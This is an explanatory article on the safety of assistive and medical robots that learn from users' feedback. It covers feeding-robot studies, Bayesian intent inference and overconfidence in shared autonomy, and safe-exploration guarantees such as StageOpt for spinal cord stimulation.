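# The safety of assistive and medical robots that learn from their users' feedback

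## What it means for a care robot to learn from its user

Assistive robots help disabled, ill and older people to eat, dress, walk and move about. Medical robots help clinicians, such as therapists and surgeons, to treat patients. Many of these machines repeat a fixed program. For example, Obi, a commercial feeding robot, follows hand-programmed paths and does not adapt to variations in its user's behaviour, according to *WAFFLE*, a paper on the timing of robot-fed bites (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025). Other robots learn by changing what they do in response to what a patient, carer or clinician tells or shows them. A mistake by the robot would often hurt the same person who gives it feedback.

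For each bite, a feeding robot skewers a piece of food, carries it to a point near the user's face and waits for a signal to go on. The most common signal in research on feeding robots is an open mouth, according to Padmanabha and colleagues, but people also open their mouths to talk. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) took a feeding robot into the homes of two people who cannot feed themselves. One has a spinal cord injury, can barely move the head and neck, and needs the fork to come right inside the mouth. Talking would have set off the standard open-mouth detector, so this user recorded a few examples of holding the mouth open continuously, and the software built a new detector from them. The other user, who has multiple sclerosis, kept the standard detector. For this user it responded only to a very wide-open mouth, so talking did not set it off.

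A feeding robot can also stop when the user is ready for a bite. Padmanabha and colleagues built a system that halts the arm when its sensors pick up signs of chewing or talking, but it also stopped short when some people opened their mouths in anticipation of the fork. A bite that comes too early is worse. *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022), a study of robot feeding in company, describes early bites as poorly tolerated because they can interrupt speech or the chewing of the last mouthful. They may also be unsafe for someone who cannot turn away.

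### The families of robot

*Physically Assistive Robots*, a 2023 review of the field by Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, distinguishes robots that assist through physical contact or movement from robots that assist through social interaction. Most of the robots relevant here are of the first kind.

Feeding arms bring food or drink to the mouth, and dressing arms draw a sleeve or trouser leg over a limb. Powered wheelchairs carry their users, and some combine the user's steering with their own, which engineers call shared autonomy. Exoskeletons are motorised frames worn over the legs, arms or trunk. They add force at the joints, and the timing of that force matters as much as its size. Powered prostheses replace a missing limb and often respond to muscle activity in what remains of it. Rehabilitation robots move a patient's limb, or resist its movement, during therapy after a stroke or injury.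 Social robots for dementia care talk to people, prompt them and keep them company, so they are more likely to do harm through distress or a missed prompt than through physical injury. Surgical robots hold instruments inside a patient while a surgeon directs them, usually from a console. The surgeon, rather than the patient, corrects the robot, and the patient may well be unconscious.

### The learning loop

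All these robots learn in the same cycle. The robot acts and receives feedback, its software makes an update based on that feedback, and the robot acts again. Engineers call this human-in-the-loop learning when a person's feedback repeatedly drives the update. *Human-in-the-loop paradigm for assistive robotics* (Cordella, Farina and Zollo, 2025) uses "human-in-the-loop" broadly, for robots that take human inputs, feedback and intentions into their control and learning. The term does not mean that a person approves each movement before the robot makes it, though it can sound like a safeguard.

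The bite-timing system of Padmanabha and colleagues runs through the cycle with each new second of sensor data. The arm starts to move from its waiting point. A motion sensor on the user's glasses and a microphone against the throat record head movement, chewing and speech. From each second of these signals, a model estimates how many seconds remain until the user wants the next bite. The arm advances if the estimate is below a threshold, such as six seconds, and stops if it is above.

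The model's estimates of waiting time are rough. For people whose data it had not seen, its average error was 2.83 seconds, compared with 3.25 seconds for always guessing the average waiting time. Even so, all 15 non-disabled people who later used the system called its timing appropriate when they ate alone, and 13 did when they ate in company. The arm can correct a poor estimate a moment later if the next signal is good.

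Feedback means any signal from a person that the robot uses to change its behaviour, whether or not the person meant to send it.

| Kind of feedback | Example | One way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Pressing a button to ask for a bite | Someone else at the table presses it |
| Correction | Pushing the arm off a bad path | The push was a spasm, or the user is too weak to push |
| Rating | Scoring an exoskeleton's help after a walk | One number covers every step of the walk |
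| Comparison | Choosing the better of two settings | Both settings were bad |
| Demonstration | Guiding the robot through an exercise by hand | The robot copies the slips too |
| Spoken remark | Asking for strawberries to go deeper into the cream | The software applies the request too widely |
| Bodily signal | Chewing, head movement, muscle activity | The same signal accompanies something else |

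People who would depend on such robots readily see these weaknesses. For *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts*, Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who rely on others to feed them, and showed them staged videos of signals working and failing. In one video the robot mistook a yawn for a request, and in another it mistook a pause for thought for the end of a sentence. One participant, an 18-year-old with cerebral palsy, asked, "What if you're talking and the robot thinks you want food?" Participants liked signalling with buttons best, partly because less can go wrong with them. Most disliked the idea of a robot that times the bites by itself. Several wanted more than one method, to suit a noisy room or a day when pressing a button is too hard.

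### What changes, and when

An update can alter three different things, and a mistake in each lasts for a different length of time.

The shortest-lived thing a care robot learns is an estimate of what the user wants now, such as a bite, a pause, or the fork out of the way. In the home study by Jenamani and colleagues, one user leaned forward to sip from a straw, and the detector registered a nod. Because a nod meant "finished", the robot moved the drink away too soon. How software makes such estimates, and why they fail, is a matter of probability that needs separate treatment.

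Stored preferences last longer. They record how fast the user wants the arm to move, how long it should wait and which gesture it should wait for. The user whose lean looked like a nod solved the problem by changing a stored preference, replacing the nod with a button. In the same study, users could change settings by speaking or typing, and a large language model turned their sentences into new values. One request concerned a button for sips, but the model also applied it to the fork and the face wiper. The user found the error by questioning the system and then worded the request more exactly. The robot repeats a wrong preference at every bite until somebody notices, so Jenamani and colleagues confined the changes to fixed ranges. Speed could only be low, medium or high, and a request could add only a pause, a wait for a gesture or a retreat from positions that the team had tested.

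The control policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses and estimates into movement. Retraining it may change the robot's behaviour in situations that nobody gave feedback about, so a policy is much harder to check than a setting. Many robots said to learn from their users do not change their policy during use. Padmanabha and colleagues trained their bite-timing model only once, and afterwards the user could adjust only the threshold. Of two people with motor impairments who tried the system at home, one chose the most cautious level and the other the most assertive.

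It also matters when the robot learns. A robot that learns before use learns from other people's data. Researchers trained the bite-timing model on data from 14 people without impairments, whom they strapped into a wheelchair to restrict their movement. Six drove the arm towards their own mouths by holding down a button. For the other eight, a researcher, out of sight, worked the button and judged from their behaviour when they were ready, so the model partly learned the researcher's judgement. Learning between sessions changes the robot while nobody is within its reach, or carries settings from one session to the next. In the home study, the preferences that each user chose at the first evaluation meal became the starting point for later meals. When a robot learns during use, the change takes effect in the middle of the task.

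When a robot learns later, what it learns fits the person better, but there is less chance to test it first. One way to reduce this problem is to let users try out what the robot has learned under safer conditions. When users in the home study taught the robot a new gesture, the arm moved to a point just outside the mouth with an empty gripper, so they could test the detector before a fork was involved.

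### Why mistakes matter more here

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. Harm is injury or damage, such as a cut lip. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, such as a fork moving towards a face. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. In their review, Nanavati and colleagues note that failures can cause choking and cuts in robot feeding, and collisions and falls in robot navigation.

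Learning mostly affects how likely harm is. The severity of harm depends more on hardware and on limits that the learning cannot change. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe a robot arm that abandons its movement if it meets more than one newton of force, about the weight of a small apple, while approaching the face. That limit makes a hard jab less likely regardless of what the software has learned about the user's wishes, but it does not stop the robot from gently delivering a mouthful while the user is still chewing the last one.

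A robot that feeds, dresses or lifts someone has to touch them, so it can't be kept behind a fence or stopped whenever a person comes near, as a factory robot can. Contact alone also doesn't show that something has gone wrong, and the user may be unable to pull away. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) presents a robot that places food inside the mouth because some users cannot lean towards a spoon. The robot uses a camera to monitor the user's face for safety, but its other hand and the utensil in it can block part of the view.

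A user's disability can also limit the feedback they give the robot. Someone with a spinal cord injury may not feel pain when a strap or a joint presses too hard below the injury. In interviews by Nanavati and colleagues, one man said that his disability had left him without a strong voice, and another said that muscle wasting limited how far he could open his mouth. The robot's tool can get in the way as well. One user in the home study controlled the screen with a tracker that followed a dot on the nose. This user could not check the screen while the wiper was at the mouth, and so could not find out what the robot was waiting for.

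Even a clear correction may come too late to stop the robot. In the version of the usual open-mouth trigger that Padmanabha and colleagues set up for comparison, the arm completes its whole path once it has detected the mouth, even if the user changes their mind. Their own system responds to the user while the arm is moving, but to prevent false stops, they made the arm complete its approach once it came within five centimetres of the mouth. From there, a word or a turn of the head no longer stops it, and the user depends on the force limits and the emergency stop.

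Silence is even harder to interpret. The home-study robot picked up food if the user pressed nothing for ten seconds, though by default it asked for confirmation before bringing the food to the user's mouth. Picking up food automatically saves a tired user effort, but the software cannot distinguish that user from one who is unable to respond.

### How much a clean record can show

Evidence about these robots comes from mathematical proofs about learning rules, laboratory experiments, tests on tissue and animals, home trials, interviews, injury and malfunction reports, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Studies with disabled participants are mostly small. Half of the 87 user-study papers in the review by Nanavati and colleagues, which left out rehabilitation robots and prostheses, involved no disabled participants. They warn against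 generalising from people without disabilities, including those who simulate one with a brace or a blindfold. The bite-timing work had 29 non-disabled participants and two with motor impairments. The *FEAST* home study had two users, both of whom co-authored the paper. In Advanced Science News' *Using machine learning robotic feeding system empowers users with mobility issues*, a Cornell researcher described a test with 13 care recipients as one of the most extensive real-world evaluations of any autonomous feeding system with its intended users.

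Simple arithmetic shows what such numbers can support. Suppose that a robot fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves open at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n* once *n* is more than a few dozen.

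A run of 300 trials without a failure supports a failure rate below about 1%, because at any higher rate such a run would occur less than one time in twenty. The real rate may be far lower, but an upper limit of 1% is not reassuring for a feeding robot. Each solid-food meal in the home study took between 11 and 19 attempts to bring food to the mouth. At 15 bites a meal, a 1% rate means a failure about every seventh meal. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 bites without a failure, or nearly two years of three meals a day.

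The home study recorded 76 such attempts. Even if none of them hurt anybody, the rate of injury per bite could be as high as 3.9%. Bites are also not independent when the same person takes them at the same table. Estimating the share of users the robot would injure therefore requires counting each person as one trial. With two unhurt users, that share could be as high as 78%, and with thirteen it could be as high as 21%.

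The formula also assumes that *p* is constant, but learning is meant to change it. If a robot updates its policy halfway through 300 clean trials, only the last 150 tested the current policy, and they support a limit of about 2% rather than 1%.

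## How a robot infers intent, and how the inference goes wrong

A care robot has to infer what its user probably wants from the signals its sensors record, such as button presses, joystick movements, breaths into a straw or a hand pushing on the robot's arm. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, sort the methods for doing this into three families. Neural networks learn the link between signals and wishes from recorded examples, but struggle with wishes missing from those examples. Model-based methods start from an explicit account of how a person thinks or moves. Probabilistic methods keep a running probability for each thing the user might want, and are easier to inspect than neural networks but depend heavily on their designers' assumptions.

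### From a press to a probability

A robot arm has two cups in front of it, and its user presses a left or right button to choose one. Before the first press, the software gives each cup a probability, called the prior. If it has no record of what the user tends to drink, the prior is 50% for each cup. The software also needs a likelihood, which is the chance that someone who wanted a particular cup would press a particular button. If the designers assume that 90% of presses are correct, the likelihood of a left press is 90% for a user who wants the left cup and 10% for a user who wants the right cup.

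Bayes' theorem combines the prior and the likelihood:

*P*(goal | press) = *P*(press | goal) × *P*(goal) ÷ *S*

Here *S* is the sum of *P*(press | goal) × *P*(goal) over every goal on the robot's list, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is the posterior, which engineers call the robot's belief. One press to the left raises the left cup's probability from 50% to 90%. That 90% becomes the prior for the next press, and a second left press raises it to 98.8%.

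People also change their minds. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* reports that an early Bayesian model of how people recognise each other's goals matched human judgements only after its designers allowed for changing goals and subgoals. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, allowed for changing goals in the software of an assistive arm. The software assumes a 10% chance at each step that the user has switched goals. If there are two cups to choose from, a 98.8% belief that the user wants a particular one would fall to 89.0% before the next command arrives.

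Buttons make the likelihood simple, but a joystick can point in any direction, so the software needs a rule that covers every possible movement. The usual rule is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model. It makes the chance of an action rise exponentially with the action's value:

*P*(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action for that goal) ÷ *Z*

*Z* is the sum of the same exponential over all the actions the person could have taken. An action's value measures how well it serves the goal. In *A Barrier Pair Method for Safe Human-Robot Shared Autonomy* (2021), for example, the value depends on how closely the user's push lines up with the direction of the target.

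The number β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, the model treats every action as equally likely whatever the person wants, so commands carry no information. As β grows, the model predicts that the person will choose the best action almost every time. If a correct press has a value of one and a wrong press a value of zero, a user who presses correctly 90% of the time has a β of about 2.2, and one who presses correctly 60% of the time has a β of about 0.4. A clear-headed user with a poor joystick has a low β, so despite its name, the parameter doesn't measure how sensible a person is. Jain and Argall fitted a single value of β to data from a pilot experiment, then tested their system with 12 able-bodied people.

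The same rule can apply to a whole path. The method in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) takes the user's path so far, adds the best route from there to a possible goal, and compares the total with the best route from the start. If the total involves a long detour, the user probably wants something else. Eight students used their body movements to steer a robot arm towards the farther of two objects. The method identified the right object for more of the journey than one that picked the nearest object.

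The path method assumes that people take short routes. Some of the students moved one joint at a time, which produces a roundabout path to any goal. According to Dragan and Srinivasa, when two objects stand in line with the starting point, a small deviation from the line also makes the method favour the farther object. A tremor could therefore have the same effect.

### From a probability to a movement

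Robots that tidy up imprecise human commands date back at least to 1963, when Goertz described manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were inexact. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many later methods amount to one formula:

movement = (1 − α) × the user's command + α × the robot's own command

The robot's own command leads towards the goal that its software estimates is most likely to be the user's. The parameter α sets the robot's share of control, from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the robot does.

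Most designs raise α as the robot's confidence grows. Jain and Argall measure confidence as the gap in probability between the two most probable goals. Below a gap of 30 percentage points, their robot gives no help. Above 90 points, it supplies 70% of the movement, its maximum. Two left presses in the cup example produce a gap of 97.6 points, so under this rule the arm would supply the full 70%.

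A robot can also help before it has settled on one goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a robot that chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost across all the goals, weighted by their probabilities. If both cups are at the far side of the table, the arm can start moving forwards before the robot knows which one the user wants. In the paper's user study, people finished faster and with less input than when the robot predicted one goal and blended its commands with the user's. Opinions were mixed, though, because some of the gain in speed came from giving users less control.

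### When the robot overrates its user

Now suppose that the person at the buttons has spasticity, a condition in which muscles tighten involuntarily, and that only 60% of this user's presses are correct. Two presses to the left then warrant much less confidence than the robot has:

- What the software calculates: 0.9² ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²) = 98.8%
- What the evidence warrants: 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 69.2%

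A third press to the left would bring the two figures to 99.9% and 77.1%.

Whether the gap matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. If fetching the wrong cup does 20 times as much harm as fetching the right one does good, perhaps because one of them holds scalding tea, the robot should act only when *p* is greater than 20 × (1 − *p*), which means above 20/21, or 95.2%. At 98.8%, the software calculates an average gain and moves the arm. At the true probability of 69.2%, the average result is a loss more than five times as large as the gain from a correct action. The software's arithmetic is correct, so checking the code for bugs would not reveal the error, which lies in what the designers assumed about the person.

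Such assumptions are often based on people without disabilities. *Intention Reasoning for User Action Sequences* notes that methods that infer intent from posture have generally been designed for people with intact physical abilities.

### From choices to preferences

The noisily rational model also turns comparisons into preferences. When there are only two options, A and B, it reduces to a logistic curve:

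*P*(the user chooses A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (*V*_A − *V*_B)))

*V*_A and *V*_B are the values that the user places on the two options. If the values are equal, the user chooses A half the time. If the user chooses A three times out of four, β times the difference in value is about 1.1. Preference learning searches for the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* treats corrections and demonstrations, as well as answers to explicit questions, as comparisons, because a person who gives a correction or demonstration has picked it over alternatives. On this view, a user who pushes a feeding arm away from the cheek has chosen the new path over the old one.

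The formula contains only the difference between the values, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Two painful exoskeleton settings can therefore produce the same record of choices as two comfortable ones. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues point out in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* that people also find it hard to rank two bad gaits. A robot that learns only from rankings cannot tell that it should offer something else.

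The formula also multiplies the difference by β, so choices alone cannot show how much of a person's consistency comes from a strong preference and how much from pressing buttons reliably. Someone who chooses the slower arm speed three times out of four may have a mild preference and press the right button reliably, or may have a strong preference and often press the wrong one. Software that assumes people press more reliably than they do will therefore underestimate how strong their preferences are.

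### How robots misread people

Overestimating the user's reliability is only one source of error. The noisily rational model treats every command as an attempt, however clumsy, to reach a goal, but a spasm is involuntary. The calculation for the cups also treats each press as independent evidence, but one spasm can press a button twice. If the second press only repeats the first, the two provide no more evidence than one, and the warranted belief for the user with spasticity drops from 69.2% to 60%.

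Wheelchair users with very little movement may steer with a sip-and-puff device, a straw that responds to hard and soft breaths. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) lists fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw among the causes of unintended commands. A cough could have the same effect. A powered leg can misread a signal mid-step, when the wearer has no time to correct the error.

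Silence is also evidence, and its weight depends on how easily the user could have objected. For example, a dressing arm might keep pulling a sleeve over a sore shoulder unless the user protests. Suppose its software starts with a 50% probability that the user is comfortable, and assumes that a user in pain would protest nine times out of ten and a comfortable user never would. Silence then raises that probability to 90.9%. If the user's voice is so weak that the microphone would register a protest in only two of ten cases of pain, silence raises it only to 55.6%. If the user cannot protest at all, silence should leave it at 50%.

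Dragan and Srinivasa report that a robot confidently and forcefully steering toward the wrong object is easy to correct, because the user quickly moves against it and its confidence falls. But their participants were students who could oppose the robot's motion, so the finding is less reassuring for users with weak muscles. These users may produce very little opposing movement, and the software will treat that as agreement.

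A model that fits someone in the morning may not fit in the evening. Farhadi and colleagues point out that muscle and brain signals vary within the same person as well as between people. Tiredness makes presses less accurate, and drugs for Parkinson's disease can wear off between doses. Suppose 90% of a user's presses are correct at breakfast and 60% at supper, and the software uses the average of 75%. After two presses towards the same cup, it will always calculate a 90% chance that the user wants that cup. That is too low at breakfast, when the figure should be 98.8%, and much too high at supper, when it should be 69.2%.

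The user may also want something that is not on the robot's list. Suppose the user is steering the arm towards a phone that lies beyond the left cup. The movement might have a likelihood of one in a thousand if the user wanted the left cup, and one in a hundred thousand if the user wanted the right one. Neither cup explains the movement well, but Bayes' theorem divides each likelihood by their total, which gives the left cup a probability of 99%.

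Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with a simulated arm in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*. When they steered the arm along the best path to a goal that was missing from its list, its belief in one of the listed goals quickly approached certainty. A rule that divided control according to that belief would have left the user with no control. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* describes experiments in which human observers coped better. When they saw a motion heading straight for an unexpected place, they came up with a new goal to explain it.

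A robot can also misread a physical correction when the user's wish is not among those it considers. In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot's list of possible wishes includes the arm's distance from the table but not its distance from her, so it interprets the push as a wish about the table. Tracking the robot's uncertainty does not solve this problem. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains that methods which do this estimate which of the listed wishes might be correct, but do not account for the possibility that none is.

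Software can also store a temporary wish as a lasting preference. A user with a mouth ulcer might ask a feeding robot for smaller bites. If the software records the size of the bite but not the reason for it, the robot will still serve tiny mouthfuls after the ulcer has healed, and each meal will take longer. In Jain and Argall's system, goal estimates fade between commands. If saved settings faded in the same way, users would have to repeat their lasting wishes, and some users find every request an effort.

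Finally, users adapt to the robot, and the software may count the adaptation as evidence that it was right. Suppose the user wants the right cup, but the arm keeps drifting to the left one until the user accepts it. If the software logs each drink as a choice, the prior for the left cup might reach 90%. With the threshold at 95.2% and the software still assuming 90% reliability, one accidental press for the left cup would be enough to bring it, while the right cup would take three presses in a row. Each mistake makes the next one more likely, and the log wrongly suggests that the user is satisfied and prefers the left cup.

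In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) identify the closed loop between a robot's predictions and its user's behaviour as a challenge for shared control. In their earlier experiment, some students followed the robot's motion without realising that it had taken control. This did no harm because the robot happened to be going where they wanted. Students also steered less precisely when the robot helped forcefully, which made their goals harder to predict.

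### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for overconfidence is to measure each user's reliability. Gopinath and colleagues did this with ten people using a sip-and-puff device. A screen showed a command such as "soft puff", the participant tried to produce it, and the software recorded how often the result differed from the command shown. The participants then steered a point along a set path. When the software was fairly certain that a command was a slip, it either blocked the command or replaced it with the one the person had probably intended.

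People were faster and more successful when the software replaced their commands, but slower than with no help when it blocked them. This was because it kept rejecting the same wrong command until they worked out the right one. The software also knew the path, and therefore which command should come next, an advantage it would lack at a dinner table.

In the cup example, a robot with an accurate estimate of the user's reliability has to wait for more evidence, because the estimate doesn't make the user any more reliable. The table is based on the assumptions that presses are independent, that both cups start at 50% and that the robot acts once its calculated belief passes 95.2%.

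| Correct presses, in reality | Correct presses, as assumed | Lead needed for one button | Average number of presses | Wrong cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| 60% | 90% | 2 | 3.8 | 30.8% |
| 60% | 60% | 8 | 37 | 3.8% |

Correcting the assumption cuts the error rate from nearly one in three to about one in 26, but the user then has to press a button an average of 37 times to get a drink, which few people would tolerate. Better hardware would help more. If larger or better-placed buttons raised the share of correct presses to 75%, and the software were updated to match, the average would fall to fewer than six presses.

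Measuring a user's reliability also takes effort. If a user gets 12 of 20 test presses right, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy is about 36% to 81%. A longer test narrows this range but tires the user, which may change their accuracy. A user whose condition varies during the day needs more than one test.

Because the user's goal may be missing from the robot's list, the robot also needs to check whether any listed goal explains the user's movements well. Zurek and colleagues measure this with β, which they estimate separately for each goal from how far the user's path strays from an efficient route to it. When β is low for every goal, the robot returns full control to the user. The robot supplies three quarters of the movement when β for the most likely goal is four, and none when it is one or below.

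Eleven people, mostly with technical backgrounds, used a simulated robot that could learn new goals from demonstrations. When their goal was not on the robot's list of known goals, they made smaller errors and needed fewer key presses than with a standard method that kept steering them towards a listed goal, but they did about as well with no assistance. They rated the robot poorly until it had learned the new goal, which took five demonstrations per task.

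This remedy may fail the people who need help most. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very unsteady user heading for a known goal can look like someone pursuing a new one. A user with spasticity who reaches shakily for a cup the robot already knows as a goal could lose its help. The system might then ask them to demonstrate the task five times without assistance. The robot would make fewer such mistakes if it compared each movement with that user's ordinary unsteadiness instead of a general standard, but this requires calibration, which the user may find tiring.

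*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* proposes that the robot learn less from a physical correction when none of the wishes on its list explains it well. This reduced unintended learning in a user study with a robot arm. With this method, the woman who wanted more distance would no longer teach the robot something false about the table, but the robot still wouldn't learn to give her more distance unless somebody added distance to the list.

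*Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) is based on the idea that users who act in ways that reveal their goal will get faster and more accurate help. With two cups side by side, for instance, pushing the joystick sideways shows which one the user wants, while pushing it forwards reveals little. However, the revealing movement may be the one the user finds hardest. The robot can also move in a way that shows its own guess, or ask a question when statistical rules suggest that the answer is worth the interruption.

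The simplest response to doubt is to withhold help. Jain and Argall justify their 30-point minimum by arguing that helping towards the wrong goal can be worse than not helping. But the rule relies on the same probabilities that a wrong assumption inflates. In the cup example, the robot calculates a gap of 97.6 points, although the evidence warrants only 38.5, so the minimum does not stop it from helping.

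### The harm of too little help

Withholding help can also harm users. Dragan and Srinivasa distinguish over-assisting, or giving unwanted help, from under-assisting, or failing to give needed help. They compared a timid robot, which never took full control, with an aggressive one, which took over once its confidence passed a threshold. When the task was hard and the robot had the right goal, every student in the study finished faster with the aggressive robot. The timid robot was faster when the robot had the wrong goal. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help saves time overall if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases.

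That figure measures only time, and the students could always finish the task themselves. Someone who can't lift a cup may go without a drink if the robot holds back. The 95.2% threshold is right only if doing nothing does no harm. If doing nothing does *c* times as much harm as a correct action does good, the robot should act when its probability of being right exceeds (20 − *c*)/21. The threshold falls to 90.5% with *c* = 1 and to 66.7% with *c* = 6. In the second case, the robot should fetch the left cup at the accurate figure of 69.2%, provided that it has no safer way to help, such as asking.

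The inflated 98.8% is still a problem, because the robot can weigh the two harms properly only if its probabilities are right. But the threshold should also depend on the user's circumstances, which affect how much harm waiting does. A robot that hesitates delays the user by a minute if a carer is in the next room, but it may leave a user who is alone until evening without water for the afternoon.

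## What can be proved about safe learning

A robot that adapts to its user has to try settings that nobody has tested on that person, and a bad setting could hurt the user. For some learning rules, researchers have proved that the chance of an unsafe trial stays below a limit chosen in advance. These proofs apply only if the user, the sensors and the machine behave as assumed. For a care robot, the assumptions need as much scrutiny as the mathematics, because the user may tire, recover or fail to report pain.

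### Exploring from a safe start

Suppose a clinician is tuning a device with a single dial, and the patient gives each setting a safety score, with scores above zero being acceptable. After a few trials, the software has to estimate the scores of untried settings. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that does this by assuming that similar settings get similar scores. For every setting, it produces a best estimate and an uncertainty, expressed as a standard deviation. The uncertainty is small near settings the patient has tried and grows with distance from them, at a rate that depends on a formula called the kernel, which the designers choose. If they assume that the body responds more smoothly than it does, the software will underestimate the uncertainty at untried settings.

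Safe exploration means trying new settings only where the data so far indicate that they will respect the limit. SafeOpt, a method from 2015, does this with a Gaussian process. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, developed it into StageOpt, which works as follows:

1. The clinician supplies at least one setting that is already known to be safe.
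2. For every other setting, the software calculates a pessimistic score, which is the estimate minus β times the uncertainty. If this score clears the limit, the setting joins the safe set.
3. The software looks for safe settings whose results might allow others to join, and tries the one it is most uncertain about.
4. It updates its estimates and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it can learn little more about where the safe set ends.
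5. It then searches within the safe set for the setting that works best.

SafeOpt expands the set of settings considered safe while also searching that set for the best one. StageOpt finishes the expansion before it starts the search, so a clinician can ask only about comfort at first and measure the benefit later. During the search, the patient can say which of two settings works better. Safety still has to be scored as a number, because a comparison cannot show that both settings were bad.

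If β is 2, a setting with an estimated score of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.7 has a pessimistic score of 0.8 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.6. The software rejects it, even though the estimate is well above zero. A trial at a nearby setting then goes well, which raises the first setting's estimate to 0.9 and cuts its uncertainty to 0.3. Its pessimistic score is then 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3, so the software allows it.

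The main version of StageOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast the score can fall as the dial turns. If a setting has a pessimistic score of 0.6 and the score can fall by at most 0.2 per notch, every setting within three notches of it is safe. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that this constant can be hard to estimate in practice. The example above follows their simpler variant, which uses only the pessimistic score.

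### What the theorem promises

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every setting that StageOpt tries while expanding the safe set is safe. The designers choose δ, which might be 5%. This guarantee covers the whole run of trials, so it is much stronger than a 5% risk on each trial, which would produce an average of five unsafe trials per hundred. They also prove that after a finite number of trials the software will have found, to within a chosen tolerance, all the safe settings it can reach from the starting point. The software may never find the best setting if a band of unsafe settings separates it from the starting point.

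The theorem holds under these assumptions:

- The starting settings really are safe.
- The true safety score varies smoothly with the setting, and the designers know a limit, *B*, on how large and irregular its variation can be.
- Errors in the reported scores are random, average out to zero and have a known typical size, σ.
- The patient's response to a given setting does not change over time.

The second and third assumptions determine how cautious the software must be, through this formula for β:

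β = *B* + σ × √(2 × (γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here γ measures how much the trials so far could have revealed about the score. If *B* is 2, σ is 0.5, γ is 10 and δ is 5%, then β is about 4.6 instead of the 2 used in the example. The setting that the software allowed there, with an estimate of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.3, would now have a pessimistic score of about −0.5, and the software would refuse it.

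Nobody can look up *B* for a particular patient, so researchers often pick a convenient β. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) set β to 2 in their tests of SafeOpt and note that this is common in the literature. The theorem's safety guarantee then applies to a patient only if 2 is large enough for that patient.

The assumption about errors is even harder to defend. Suppose the patient under-reports discomfort, so every score is 0.5 too high. Correcting the scores for the setting with an estimate of 0.9 lowers its estimate to 0.4 and its pessimistic score to −0.2, so the software has allowed a setting that may be unsafe.

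More trials can make this worse. For example, a setting may have a true score of −0.2 that the patient reports as 0.3. While the uncertainty is 0.3, the pessimistic score is −0.3 and the software refuses the setting. If more trials of nearby settings reduce the uncertainty to 0.1, the pessimistic score rises to 0.1 and the software allows it. The extra trials reduce the random error that kept the software cautious, but they don't correct the bias in the patient's reports.

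Patients may under-report because they cannot feel the harm, or because they fear that a complaint will end the treatment. Raising the limit from 0 to 0.5 would cancel the bias in this example, but only a clinician who knew the size of the bias could choose that figure. The stricter limit would exclude comfortable settings for a patient who reports accurately.

### Two tests on patients

Sui and colleagues tested StageOpt on spinal cord stimulation, which sends electrical current to the spinal cord to help a paralysed person move. A bad pattern of current can be painful or set back rehabilitation. One person with tetraplegia, paralysis that affects all four limbs, took part in 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. StageOpt chose which of the 32 electrode channels to use and judged the benefit from preferences. For each choice, the team searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths.

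The physicians were confident that StageOpt had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. It tried no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns worked better than the best one the physicians had chosen.

If the trials were independent, 564 without an unsafe pattern would support a rate below about 0.5% for this patient, by the formula for clean runs given earlier. The trials were not independent, because StageOpt deliberately moves outwards from patterns that have already gone well. Since only one patient was tested, up to 95% of patients could still have an unsafe trial. The result also depends on what the safety score could register, because a pattern is defined as unsafe when it scores below the threshold.

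Sui and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the patient's condition and response would stay the same. But the therapy is meant to change the patient. If ten weeks of training make the nerves more responsive, a current that was comfortable in the first week may be too strong in the last. StageOpt never removes a setting from its safe set, so it would need another rule, such as retesting or discarding old data, to allow for this.

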